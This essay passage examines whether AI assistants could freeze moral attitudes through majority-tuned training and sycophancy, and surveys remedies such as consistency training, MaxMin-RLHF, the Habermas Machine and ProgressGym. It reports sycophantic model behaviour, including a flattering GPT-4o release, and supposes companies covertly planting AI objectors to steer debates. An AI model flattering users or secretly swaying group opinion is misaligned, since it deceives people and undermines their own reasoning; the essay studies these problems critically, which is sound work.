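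The most useful test for a freeze would be to give the same people, months later, a strong new argument against the view they had adopted. If they had reflected, they should still be able to respond to it. If talking to the chatbot had made them harder to persuade than people who never used one, it would have changed their moral attitudes once and made another change less likely.

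## If there are no moral facts, is a freeze a loss?

Suppose researchers keep running tests like these and find a freeze. By 2060, attitudes to keeping hens in cages have hardly moved for thirty years, and new arguments make little difference. Nine people in ten think cages are fine, their assistants give them answers they like, and they buy the eggs they want. A sceptic could ask what is bad about this. If there are no moral facts, these people aren't mistaken about cages, and they have what they prefer, so it's hard to see whom the freeze has harmed.

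The challenge assumes that there are no moral facts and that people have what they prefer. Moral anti-realists deny that moral facts exist objectively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, some, including error theorists, think moral properties don't exist at all, while others think they exist but aren't objective. Error theorists find the challenge hardest to answer, because they can't say that a freeze wrongs anyone.

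Error theorists can't say that a freeze wrongs anyone, but they also can't say that slave traders wronged their captives. If the absence of wrongdoing showed that a freeze was no loss, it would show the same about the slave trade. Nor can error theorists say that people have a moral right to keep their current attitudes. They can still talk about preferences, and a freeze is a loss to anyone it leaves with less of what they want. So the premise to test is that people under a freeze have what they prefer.

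### Content either way

The egg buyers' contentment is weak evidence for the sceptic. If attitudes had changed and Parliament had banned cages in 2045, most people in 2060 would probably be content with that too.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) discusses this problem with nudges in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. Nudges steer people's choices without restricting them, as when an employer enrols workers in a pension but lets them opt out. Designers of nudges often aim to make people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein points out that a nudge sometimes shapes the preferences by which people later judge it, and that people may be content with the results of either of two different nudges. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test of people's own judgement gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy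 either way. They suggest that comparing people's welfare might settle some of these cases, though the comparison is difficult.

### Preferences about preferences

People also care about how they come by their preferences. Such preferences about preferences are called second-order, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made them well known in 1971.

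Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true (one species is native there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Now suppose the pill made an error theorist approve of keeping animals in cages. She thinks there are no moral facts, so she can't complain that it led her away from the moral truth. But she wanted to make up her own mind, and she can object that somebody else did it for her, as she might object to a friend who had been managing her opinions for years.

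Many people seem to have preferences like this. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and others surveyed about 1,000 Americans on moral questions. Many said they wouldn't change their view on subjects like abortion even if they changed their mind about relevant facts. But people generally approved of society settling these questions through some kind of reflection, such as democratic votes or debates between well-meaning experts. A rater comparing two answers about eggs doesn't get to express that preference.

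But some second-order preferences favour a freeze. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. He would welcome an assistant that kept his values from changing, as would many religious parents.

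Second-order preferences can also change. People who grow up with assistants may stop minding who shapes their views, and then nobody in 2060 would have this complaint. People alive now could still dislike the prospect, as they can dislike the thought of their grandchildren forgetting them.

### The people whom ratings miss

The sceptic's premise is false for the captives on a Bristol slave ship, who had strong preferences about the slave trade and got none of what they wanted. Their preferences are as real under error theory as under any other view, but an AI assistant built at the time would not have been trained on them, because nobody would have paid the captives to rate its answers.

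Pooled ratings can also miss how strongly people hold a preference. Suppose a custom keeps ten of a village's 100 people from using the main well. The other 90 would each pay £5 a year to keep the custom, and the ten would each pay £500 to end it, for totals of £450 and £5,000. If all 100 rate an assistant's answers about the well, they split 90–10, and the reward model scores the answer that defends the custom about 2.2 points higher. The scores would be the same if the ten hardly cared. Money is a poor measure, since the ten are probably the poorest people in the village, but a better measure would presumably show an even larger difference between the two groups.

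Animals don't rate an AI assistant's answers, so someone would have to infer what hens, for example, want before developers could count their preferences. Dale and Saad list the preferences of every being with moral standing as one possible target for AI, but companies usually leave animals out.

This complaint has two weaknesses. Under error theory, a person who doesn't care about the captives makes no mistake, so their preferences give him no reason to act. And if the people a norm harms have learned to expect little or to hide what they think, they may appear satisfied even in a careful survey. Still, the sceptic's claim that people have what they prefer is false wherever a norm harms people who want it to end.

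### Norms that stop working

A norm can also harm the people who believe in it. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014, many families washed and touched the bodies of their dead, as custom and religion required. The bodies were highly infectious, so these funerals spread the disease. At first, burial teams in protective suits often took bodies away without ceremony, and some families hid their dead. Later that year, the World Health Organization worked with Christian and Muslim groups on a new procedure that let relatives pray and take part without touching the body.

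We can explain why this was better without appealing to moral facts. The families wanted to honour the dead and to stay alive, and the old way of honouring the dead had begun to endanger the living. An assistant that only reflected what mourners had wanted before the epidemic would have helped them plan dangerous funerals. The same reasoning applies to slower changes, as in the DeepMind model, where people's values lag behind a drifting environment. It also applies to catastrophes, which nearly everyone prefers to avoid, and this is why Kenward and Sinclair's Minimal Principle doesn't depend on moral facts.

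An error theorist can object that a freeze would preserve norms that frustrate the aims of the people who hold them, but this objection doesn't apply to norms that serve their holders. The slave trade was profitable for Bristol merchants, so their wish to make money never gave them a reason to stop.

### What a person owes her later selves

If attitudes would have changed without AI, perhaps a freeze is a loss for the people today's users would have become. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as having a child, which teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about most. People can't weigh such a choice by their current values alone, because the choice will change those values.

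Richard Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between a job in conservation and one in the police. The conservation job suits her present values. The police job would frustrate her now, but the training would make her value conformity more, and she would then be slightly happier there than in conservation. Pettigrew treats a person as a group of her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the group by taking a weighted average of what each self values.

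Leave out her past selves and suppose that, out of 10, Aneri's present self gives the conservation job a 7 and the police a 3. In conservation her values would stay the same, so her later self would also give that job a 7. In the police, her later self would give the police an 8. If the present self has weight w, the options are worth:

- conservation: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7
- police: 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

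She should join the police only if w is below 0.2. With equal weights, the police job is worth 5.5 and she should turn it down.

The same figures can describe a young woman who is content with cages. If her assistant keeps her that way, her present and later selves both score her life at 7. If she comes to hate cages and spends her weekends protesting, her present self scores that life at 3 and her later self scores it at 8. Pettigrew's method then favours the freeze unless her present self gets very little weight. The protester has no complaint about the freeze, because she never exists if it happens.

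The scores may not be comparable in any case. Pettigrew explains that a utility scale is like a temperature scale, so if we double every number and add 1, the new numbers describe the same preferences equally well. If this turns the police officer's 8 into 17, Aneri should join the police whenever w is below about 0.71, although nobody's preferences have changed. Any verdict therefore depends on finding a common scale for different selves. Pettigrew has proposed one, but Paul doubts that such comparisons are meaningful and objects that he treats a person's future selves like strangers.

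Future selves have a stronger complaint when they will exist whatever happens. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to send a tenth of his pension to charity, although he expects that by retirement he'll want his children to have the money. If he signs, the retired Fernando will have to live with a choice he dislikes. An assistant that keeps acting on a person's old values after they have changed does the same thing to her.

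In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew describes the present self as having "something akin to a moral duty" to its past and future selves. An error theorist can't accept that if the duty is meant to be a moral fact. But most people care about what will happen to them in twenty years, which gives them a reason to consider their future selves. They also have a reason to keep their options open, since they don't know what they will want. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit advised approaching big decisions in steps that can be undone, such as living together before marrying. By the same reasoning, a freeze would be a smaller loss if people could leave it.

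### The case for keeping some norms fixed

So far the comparison has been with moral change that people would welcome, but many changes aren't like that. In 1928 Jewish Germans were full citizens, and many of their neighbours treated them as such. Ten years later, a large part of the population accepted laws that forbade Jews to marry other Germans or work in many professions. An assistant that had kept German attitudes as they were in 1928 would have preserved a lot of prejudice, but it would probably have saved lives.

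A commenter on *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks quasi-realists shouldn't defer to the moral judgement of future societies. Quasi-realists think moral talk expresses attitudes but can still be correct. The commenter expects the ideas that flourish in future societies to be better in some ways and worse in others. Attitudes can spread because they sound good or suit powerful people. Someone who would hate the attitudes of 2060 has no reason to want them to arrive sooner.

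People also gain from settled norms. People who might be enslaved are safer where slavery is unthinkable than where it is openly debated. This gain doesn't depend on moral facts, because it comes from being able to plan a life without worrying that others will change the norms.

An assistant that unsettles people who didn't ask for it also overrides their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes universities as places that set out to transform their students, but students know roughly what they are signing up for. A widow who asks for a quiche recipe for her husband's funeral hasn't agreed to be changed, and she would reasonably resent a paragraph about hens in battery cages. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that there is a moral duty not to interfere when others choose experiences that will change who they are. That duty seems to forbid an assistant from talking people out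 of such experiences as well as pushing people into them. Error theorists would deny that the duty exists, but the widow would resent the paragraph even if they were right.

In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), William MacAskill writes that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, we should favour values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Norms that protect dissenters would then be among the last to be abandoned. The Russian socialist would object, because he wants to protect his ideals from this kind of exploration.

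### Can a moral realist say more?

A moral realist, who thinks there are objective moral facts, can say a freeze may trap people in error. If caging hens is wrong, it will still be wrong in 2060, however content egg buyers are. But the realist also needs some reason to think moral change would bring people closer to the truth.

Evolutionary debunking arguments make this harder. As Dale and Saad explain, these arguments combine the claim that natural selection shaped some or all human values with the claim that it doesn't track moral truth. If both claims are true, those values are like the belief about baobabs. In the most ambitious version, human values are so mistaken that nobody can make even a reasonable guess at the right ones. A realist who accepted this couldn't say whether a freeze was better or worse than change. Dale and Saad consider arguments that target all values the least plausible,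 and stress that the whole approach is controversial.

Narrower arguments are more useful to the realist. François Jaquet argues that people discount the interests of other species because of tribal instincts. If he's right, the egg buyers' approval of cages is suspect in a particular way, and a freeze would preserve a view that its holders have a specific reason to doubt. An error theorist has nothing quite like this, because she already thinks all their moral claims are untrue. (The argument doesn't prove that cages are wrong, since a belief with a bad origin can still be correct.)

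Constructivists take a middle position, that moral facts are whatever a suitable procedure would produce from people's own attitudes. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop that view after reflecting with full information, it's false, even though no moral fact exists independently of what people think. This makes room for moral error, and the philosopher Caroline Arruda argues that constructivists need to explain how moral progress is possible. If constructivists are right, an assistant that stops people from reflecting keeps them from reaching moral truths that depend on their own attitudes.

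But the procedure starts from the attitudes people actually have. Sharon Street, a leading constructivist, accepts that a different course of evolution would have led to different moral facts. Presumably different assistants could too. If assistants shaped people's attitudes deeply enough, the result of reflection might also change, and nobody in 2060 would be making a mistake.

Dale and Saad recommend that AIs err toward changing their own values too little in response to debunking arguments, because handling one philosophical argument badly could make a safe AI dangerous, whereas handling it well won't make an otherwise dangerous AI safe. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who must avoid fatal mistakes but can make smaller ones as long as she eventually recovers from them. So they also want human overseers to be able to correct the AI.

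One proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a simple test, researchers might give three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories, show them fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, and ask them to vote on killing a fictional person for a slightly bigger budget, with one vote against being enough to stop it.

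This caution is sensible for an AI that controls weapons or money, but in an assistant that advises hundreds of millions of people, it would strengthen the influence of existing attitudes. Dale and Saad's safeguard is correction by overseers, but the overseers may be asking the same assistant what to think.

Someone unsure whether moral facts exist could reason that a freeze would be a serious moral loss if they do and no moral loss if they don't, so even a small chance that they exist counts against a freeze. But this argument works only if moral attitudes are more likely to change toward the facts than away from them. It also depends on comparing a moral loss with the ordinary preferences a freeze might satisfy, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that.

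### Complaints that need no moral facts

An error theorist can accept each of these complaints, including the one against change:

| Who could complain | About what | What they would ask of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to make up their own minds | Someone else shaped their attitudes | Tell them when an answer only reflects common opinion, and let them choose how much challenge they get |
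| People whom a norm harms | The ratings left them out or counted them lightly | Find out what they want and how strongly, and mention their objections |
| People whose conditions have changed | A norm no longer gets them what they want | Give them the new facts and say which customs those facts affect |
| People whose values have changed | The assistant still acts on the old ones | Notice the change, and avoid commitments they can't undo |
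| People who like a norm as it is | The assistant keeps trying to unsettle them | Leave the subject alone unless they raise it |

People harmed by a norm and people who like it will often make conflicting requests. A villager who asks for help drafting rules for the well wants a document, and the ten people who can't use the well want him to hear from them before he writes it. If there are no moral facts, neither side is objectively right, but the developer still has to choose a default, and people on one side or the other will get less of what they want. The sceptic can defend a default of helping the villager without raising the others' objections, but not by claiming that everyone already has what they prefer.

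## How can assistants serve preferences and keep dissent alive?

An assistant can write the villager's rules for the well and add a sentence about the ten people those rules shut out. That is easy in one conversation, but a developer needs a way to train a model to do this when it talks to hundreds of millions of people. Researchers have tried changing how a model answers one person, how it answers people in general, how it helps groups, and how it keeps up with historical change. Some of these measures weaken one cause of a freeze but strengthen another.

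### Training a model not to agree

In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google wrote training examples that paired a true or false claim with an invented user's opinion of it. The right answer never depended on the opinion, so the models learned to ignore it. After this training, they repeated a user's view up to 10% less often.

Moral questions seldom have an agreed answer to train on. In 2025, Alex Irpan and others at Google DeepMind avoided this problem with consistency training. The model answers a plain question, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also mentions what the user thinks, so nobody has to decide which answer is right. The method made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. Anthropic also reports halving automatic side-taking in relationship disputes. *ELEPHANT* measured subtler kinds of agreement and found that existing fixes worked less well on them.

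Consistency training has a serious drawback for moral change. It makes a model give everyone the answer it would give someone who stated no view, and majority tuning shapes that answer. If a white woman in Alabama in 1955 had asked whether she was wrong to invite a Black colleague to dinner, a sycophantic assistant would have supported her, but a consistent one tuned to raters in her state would have told her, as her family did, that she was wrong. If a company removes sycophancy but keeps majority tuning, everyone hears the common view, including reformers.

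Customers may also object, as they did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the change applied to people using the free plan, the cheapest paid plan or no account. The main GPT-6 model for subscribers on more expensive plans did not change.

### Speaking for whoever isn't there

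An assistant can also mention the point of view of someone who isn't in the conversation. It could give the man who snapped at his niece about eggs one sentence on why she might have been upset. This would restore some of the challenge that agreement removes. In Cheng's experiments, affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of adding just that sentence, though it would be easy to give two groups the same reply with and without it.

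The assistant has heard only one side, so it has to guess what the niece thinks and may guess badly. Developers could use *ELEPHANT*'s paired versions of each dispute to train for fairness in quarrels, by lowering the reward whenever a model clears both people of blame. This is harder for the hens, since no forum posts or ratings record their side.

### Showing the range of views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and others, describes three ways for a model to reflect the views of people who disagree. The model can set out the range of reasonable answers, let each user steer it toward a chosen outlook, or give each answer as often as people in a population would.

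The most direct way to keep minority views from dropping out is for assistants to describe the range of views on a question. In 2025, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured how well eight models do this, using 60 questions and 1,209 Americans. Their score is the share of distinct views on a question whose holders feel that the answer represents them. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect. If there were five views on caging hens, the holders of about two would feel represented by a typical answer.

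Longer answers would raise the score, but users may not read them. Deciding which views count as reasonable is a harder problem. A fair-minded Englishman listing the reasonable views on the slave trade in 1750 might have covered tariffs, insurance and the rights of the Royal African Company but left out Quaker objections to the trade itself.

Sara Fish and colleagues propose a rule for choosing which statements to include. Roughly, if there is room for five statements, any fifth of the population that shares a view is guaranteed one. The rule requires no judgement about which views are reasonable, but a view held by 5% of people is guaranteed a place only if the list has at least 20 statements, and most reforms spend a long time below 5% support.

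### Tuning that keeps the minority

Developers can also change how training handles split ratings. Xiao and colleagues, who described preference collapse, proposed a remedy they call preference matching. It drops the usual penalty for departing from the original model and adds a bonus for spreading answers out, equal to −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of answer y. The model then scores highest on average when each answer's probability is proportional to e^r(y), where r(y) is the answer's reward.

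If 80 raters in 100 prefer the answer that defends cages, that answer scores 1.39 points higher than the one that condemns them. The tuned model then defends cages exactly four times as often as it condemns them, whatever the original model said, so it still condemns them a fifth of the time. In tests on small models, a practical version of this method came 29% to 41% closer to the raters' preferences than standard tuning, by the team's own measure.

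MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and others published in 2024, protects minorities more strongly. It sorts raters into groups with similar tastes, fits a reward model to each, and trains the assistant to maximize the score of whichever group is worst off. Suppose the majority gets 1 point each time the model defends cages, and the minority gets 1 point each time it condemns them. The worst-off group's score is highest when the model defends cages half the time and condemns them the other half.

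| Tuning rule | Condemns cages, if 20% of raters do | Condemns cages, if 1% of raters do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning, penalty weight 0.1 | 1 answer in a million | Practically never |
| Preference matching | 20% | 1% |
| Worst-off group | 50% | 50% |

(The standard figures assume that the original model gave both answers equally often.) In the MaxMin experiments, the minority groups' results improved by more than 33% and the majority's didn't get worse. In the right-hand column, a group of 1% gets as much say as everyone else combined, which is a risk because that group could just as well want to bring back child labour as to free hens.

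Jury learning, from Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022), lets a person decide how to weight different raters' judgments. The system learns to predict how each rater would judge a text. A developer then picks the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men with at least four Black jurors, and the system predicts its verdict. Practitioners who tried this on toxic online comments chose varied juries, which changed 14% of the decisions.

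A jury could have helped with the language of reform, since filters for offensive language have wrongly flagged many tweets by African Americans. But the system can only predict the judgments of people who have rated something, so no choice of jurors could have included the captives on a Bristol ship. It also needs data on who the raters are.

If an assistant samples its views, condemning cages in one answer out of five, each user hears only one view, chosen by chance. Giving both views in every answer seems better for a person deciding what to do. Sampling may suit stories, slogans and drafts, which would otherwise all be alike.

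### Devil's advocates

Groups can lose dissent even when some members privately disagree. In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested one remedy, a language model that played devil's advocate while groups made decisions with the help of an AI's recommendation. Some versions argued against the group's majority and others against the recommendation. The latter showed signs of helping groups judge when to rely on the recommendation, and the added workload was usually small.

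An appointed objector may be a weak substitute for a sincere one. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two in human groups in 2001. Groups with a real dissenter produced more original thoughts than groups with someone playing the role, and role-played dissent tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed. This fits older research on minority influence, which suggests that a minority needs to seem consistent and confident to sway others. A chatbot's dissent may have the same weakness as role-played dissent, because people know the chatbot has nothing to lose by disagreeing.

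An AI objector that hid the fact that it was an AI would be worse. In Centola and colleagues' naming game, a few planted players could change the whole group's choice of name, so a company that secretly added AI objectors to a debate could decide its outcome. People would have no way of knowing how many of the objectors were real.

Assistants could also help human dissenters get a hearing. Lisa Argyle and others reported in 2023 on 1,574 people who discussed gun control online. Some had an AI that suggested more respectful ways to phrase a message before they sent it. Their conversations went better, and people became more willing to let the other side have its say, but their views on guns didn't change. That may be a good result if moral friction works slowly and depends on people staying in the conversation. But if it works by shock, as Garrison thought, softer phrasing weakens it.

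### The Habermas Machine

The largest tests of AI in group discussion come from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A session covers one question and takes about 15 minutes:

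1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a short opinion in private.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and gives the group its leading candidates. The counting method keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
4. Members rank the statements and write private criticisms of the winner.
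5. The system writes new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the group votes again.

Ordinary preference tuning fits one reward to everybody. This system predicts each person's ranking of drafts separately, so a dissenter's low opinion of a draft counts as a vote instead of being averaged with everyone else's.

The researchers ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. In one, a member of each group was trained to mediate and promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were crowdworkers with a few minutes each, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators.

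The criticism step is the most useful part for keeping dissent alive. Between 64% and 68% of people preferred the revised statement to the first one. To test whether people liked the later draft only because they had worked on it, the researchers ran another experiment in which some groups got machine revisions made without their criticisms. The groups still ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

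Dissenters made up 29% of members on average. Tessler and colleagues turned each text into numbers that placed it between "agree" and "disagree". They found that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's share, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Suppose the majority's opinions average 8 on a ten-point scale and the minority's average 2. The first statement would fall at about 6.3 and the revised one at about 5.8. This shift toward the minority is modest, but it is in the opposite direction from majority tuning.

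The results for people's opinions are less encouraging for dissenters. The researchers scored a group's agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so an 80–20 split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share with unanimous opinions rose from 23% to 39%. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds where people had disagreed, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge.

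So the statements leaned toward the minority while the members leaned toward the majority. A tool that makes small groups agree could make a country's opinions more alike if everyone used it. But a minority view can also become the majority view this way. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to mirror the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The groups moved the same way on about five of the nine questions, and the slant of the machine's statements didn't predict the shifts. The researchers surveyed people straight after each session, so it's unclear how long the changes lasted.

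The machine also can't check facts, so an ill-informed group will get a well-written but ill-informed statement. Five Bristol merchants in 1750 would probably have agreed easily on a statement defending the slave trade.

### Criticism and later versions

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) collects objections to the whole approach. It cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted people to aim their discussions at consensus, and Palomo Hernández, who points out that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what discussion is for. It concludes that people's approval isn't enough, and that they should be able to trace how the system used their words and contest it.

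*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines "common ground" as claims that people accept for the sake of the conversation, without having to believe them deeply. This weaker definition leaves some room for dissent, since a good statement could spell out what the group still disagrees about, and a vote could then settle it. Other tools map disagreement instead of seeking agreement. Pol.is, for example, groups people by how they vote on each other's statements and shows them where the groups differ.

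*Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits the pace even of a system that can take in thousands of opinions. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would make it much easier to include minorities, but it would also remove the friction of people dealing with each other directly. The merchant's representative may hear out the Quaker's representative without the merchant ever learning of it.

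### Learning from nine centuries

All these measures work with the opinions people hold now. ProgressGym uses models of past centuries to train an assistant on how opinions change. To build these models, Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained a small and a large model on the text from each century. They then used about 5,100 questions to rate each model's morals on 19 scales, such as how strongly it follows the rule "do not deceive".

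The assistant learns from each century's model in turn, and there are three tests:

- In Follow, the assistant has to match each century's values as they change.
- In Predict, it scores for being close to the values of later centuries.
- In Coevolve, the model that plays the people also learns from the assistant's output, so the assistant can hold it back. The score shows how close the people's values stay to those of later centuries.

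The simplest method is to retrain the assistant on each century's preferences. The more ambitious one is to extend the trend in those preferences and train the assistant on the forecast. If 10% of people condemned a practice in one century and 30% in the next, a straight-line forecast for the century after that is 50%.

The results don't show a clear advantage for forecasting over following. In Predict, a method that only followed got the highest score (31.7, against 31.3 for the best forecast). In Coevolve, the best forecasting method got 39.0 and the best following method got 38.6. The forecasting methods that used RLHF there damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Straight-line forecasts did worse than following or a more complicated forecast. The researchers call the results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

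The models' historical grounding is also limited. About 69% of the text, by number of characters, comes from one collection of legal documents, which begins in 1710. Nearly all of it is in English. The researchers started from a modern model, Llama 3, and found that their versions reflected the values of past centuries only to a limited extent.

Even a perfect version of ProgressGym would be a seriously flawed moral guide, because it measures progress by closeness to whatever people came to think later. An assistant that forecast American opinion on alcohol in 1919 would have urged everyone toward Prohibition, which the country repealed in 1933. ProgressGym predicts moral change, but someone would still have to decide which changes to encourage.

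Some of the same researchers have since proposed a way to measure entrenchment directly, the Martingale Score (Zhonghao He, Qiu and others, 2025). It is based on a rule from probability theory that a rational person can't predict which way her opinion will move when she thinks longer, because if she could, she would already have changed it. The researchers checked whether a model's starting belief predicted how its belief changed as it reasoned. On forecasting, paper reviews and value-laden questions, it usually did, and the models became surer of what they had started with. Developers could use such a score to find models whose reasoning only makes them surer of a common view. Other proposals focus on the user, such as Google DeepMind's adaptive alignment, which would reduce an assistant's influence when its user's circumstances change.

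### What the developers' rules say

Companies have begun to write some of these aims into public documents. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values it wants its assistant to have, in training. OpenAI reorganized its counterpart, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency, and care.

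| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Claude should avoid sycophancy, and may voice concerns but should respect choices within a user's own life | GPT answers objectively by default. A user can ask for a slant, but GPT shouldn't infer one from what the user seems to want to hear |
| Reflection | Claude should weigh a person's deeper goals and long-term flourishing as well as the request | GPT should check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection |
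| Dependence | Only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection is acceptable | GPT should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act |

The OpenAI entries rely on Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Infobae also describes a rule on memory. When GPT compares job offers, it may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, as long as it shows them to her and lets her correct them. That would help her notice when the assistant's picture of her is out of date.

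Both documents aim at something closer to considered preferences than to ratings, but they differ in what a user can switch off. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles, which in his summary of the February 2025 edition included the rules on objectivity and sycophancy. GPT may therefore take a user's side if told to. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement, which makes it harder for outsiders to say when Claude has broken a rule.

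Neither company asks its assistant to start moral arguments. Anthropic's document describes moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful, and OpenAI's revision dropped the section "Love humanity", a cut Mowshowitz thinks was a mistake. An August 2026 update clarified how ChatGPT should treat false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This could help when a user assumes that hens don't feel pain, but not when the baker asks where to find the cheapest eggs, because his question contains nothing false.

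### Do models follow the rules?

Assistants often don't manage both. In February 2025 OpenAI published an edition of its Model Spec that included the rule "Don't be sycophantic". The Decoder reported that OpenAI promised future models would act as a firm sounding board and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". Ten weeks later the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

OpenAI still says its models don't fully reflect the latest Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that Claude's constitution gives little idea of how Anthropic uses it in training, which makes any gap harder to explain.

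Outsiders have started to measure how closely models follow their developers' guidelines. In 2025 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in those guidelines, using other models as judges. Compliance differed by up to 20% between companies. Jifan Zhang and others wrote over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values, such as kindness and frankness. On requests where OpenAI's models disagreed sharply with one another, frequent violations of the Spec were 5 to 13 times as likely. That's worrying for dissent, since an assistant that challenges its user is nearly always trading one value off against another. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the new examples in the October edition have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

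In November 2025 Anthropic published results from a test that comes close to measuring whether models mention dissent. It used pairs of political requests written from opposite sides. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs but acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 28% of replies. For Claude Opus 4.1 the figures were 95% and 46%. Some requests were for persuasive essays, which aren't expected to present the other side's case, and both models are now old. Still, a model can treat two users evenly without presenting an objection to either of them.

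### Do people want to be challenged?

In several of the studies described earlier, people preferred agreement, so an assistant that challenges its users may lose them to one that doesn't. However, in the study by Park and others, people most often wanted to consult an adviser that shared their values but reached a different decision, and members of the Habermas Machine's groups preferred statements that incorporated their opponents' criticisms. People seem to accept a challenge more easily when it starts from something they care about, or when they can respond.

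A second complaint is that nobody asked for the assistant's comment. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good, and an assistant that follows a recipe with a lecture on the user's character is being paternalistic. But a sentence about the ten villagers who can't use the well is there for their good, not for the good of the man drafting the rules. He may find it intrusive, and he can ignore it, but it isn't paternalistic.

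The complaint is strongest where the moral question is remote from the request, as with the widow who wants a quiche recipe for a funeral. A sensible default might depend on what the user is doing:

- If she asks whether something is right, the assistant gives the main objections, including unpopular ones.
- If she asks for help with something that directly affects people who aren't present, it mentions their interest once, briefly, and then does the task.
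- If she asks for anything else, it leaves the subject alone.

The baker's question about cheap eggs falls under the last rule unless hens count as people who aren't present, and reformers and their opponents disagree about whether they do. The rules therefore protect users from lectures but leave some of the least questioned practices unchallenged. A developer could reduce this problem by letting each user set how much challenge they want. The people who most need challenge probably won't choose it, since over half of those who tried three kinds of AI in Ibrahim's experiment picked the sycophantic one.

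People tend to put down anyone who seems morally superior, so an assistant will probably be better received if it reports what objectors think than if it gives its own verdict. Lena Slachmuijlder, who works on digital peacebuilding, argues in an article for the Kroc Institute that developers should build in friction. She borrows the researcher Jonathan Stray's standard of "maximum equal approval", under which an answer succeeds if people on opposing sides agree equally that it represented them fairly, even if they still disagree with each other.

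### Who chooses the dissent?

Stray's test covers how an answer portrays a view, but someone must first choose which views to include. Choosing by popularity leaves out reforms that few people support yet. Choosing by who is affected would have included the captives in 1750, but deciding who can be affected requires a moral judgement, and that judgement changes when a society starts to care about animals. Experts could choose, but they have their own blind spots.

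For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in some places where they didn't. This is more open than deciding in private, but a survey pools judgements in much the same way as preference tuning does. It's therefore more likely to correct a company that has drifted from common opinion than to bring in a view that hardly anyone holds yet.

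Choosing views at random might be fairer to small minorities. When a user asks a moral question, the assistant could add to the common answers one view drawn at random from those that at least, say, one rater in a hundred holds and can support with reasons. Nobody at the company would pick the view, and users would see many such views over the years. Most would be wrong or odd, and some would be vile, so a developer would want to exclude some of them. The company would then be deciding again which views users see, though over fewer views. Nobody seems to have tested this.

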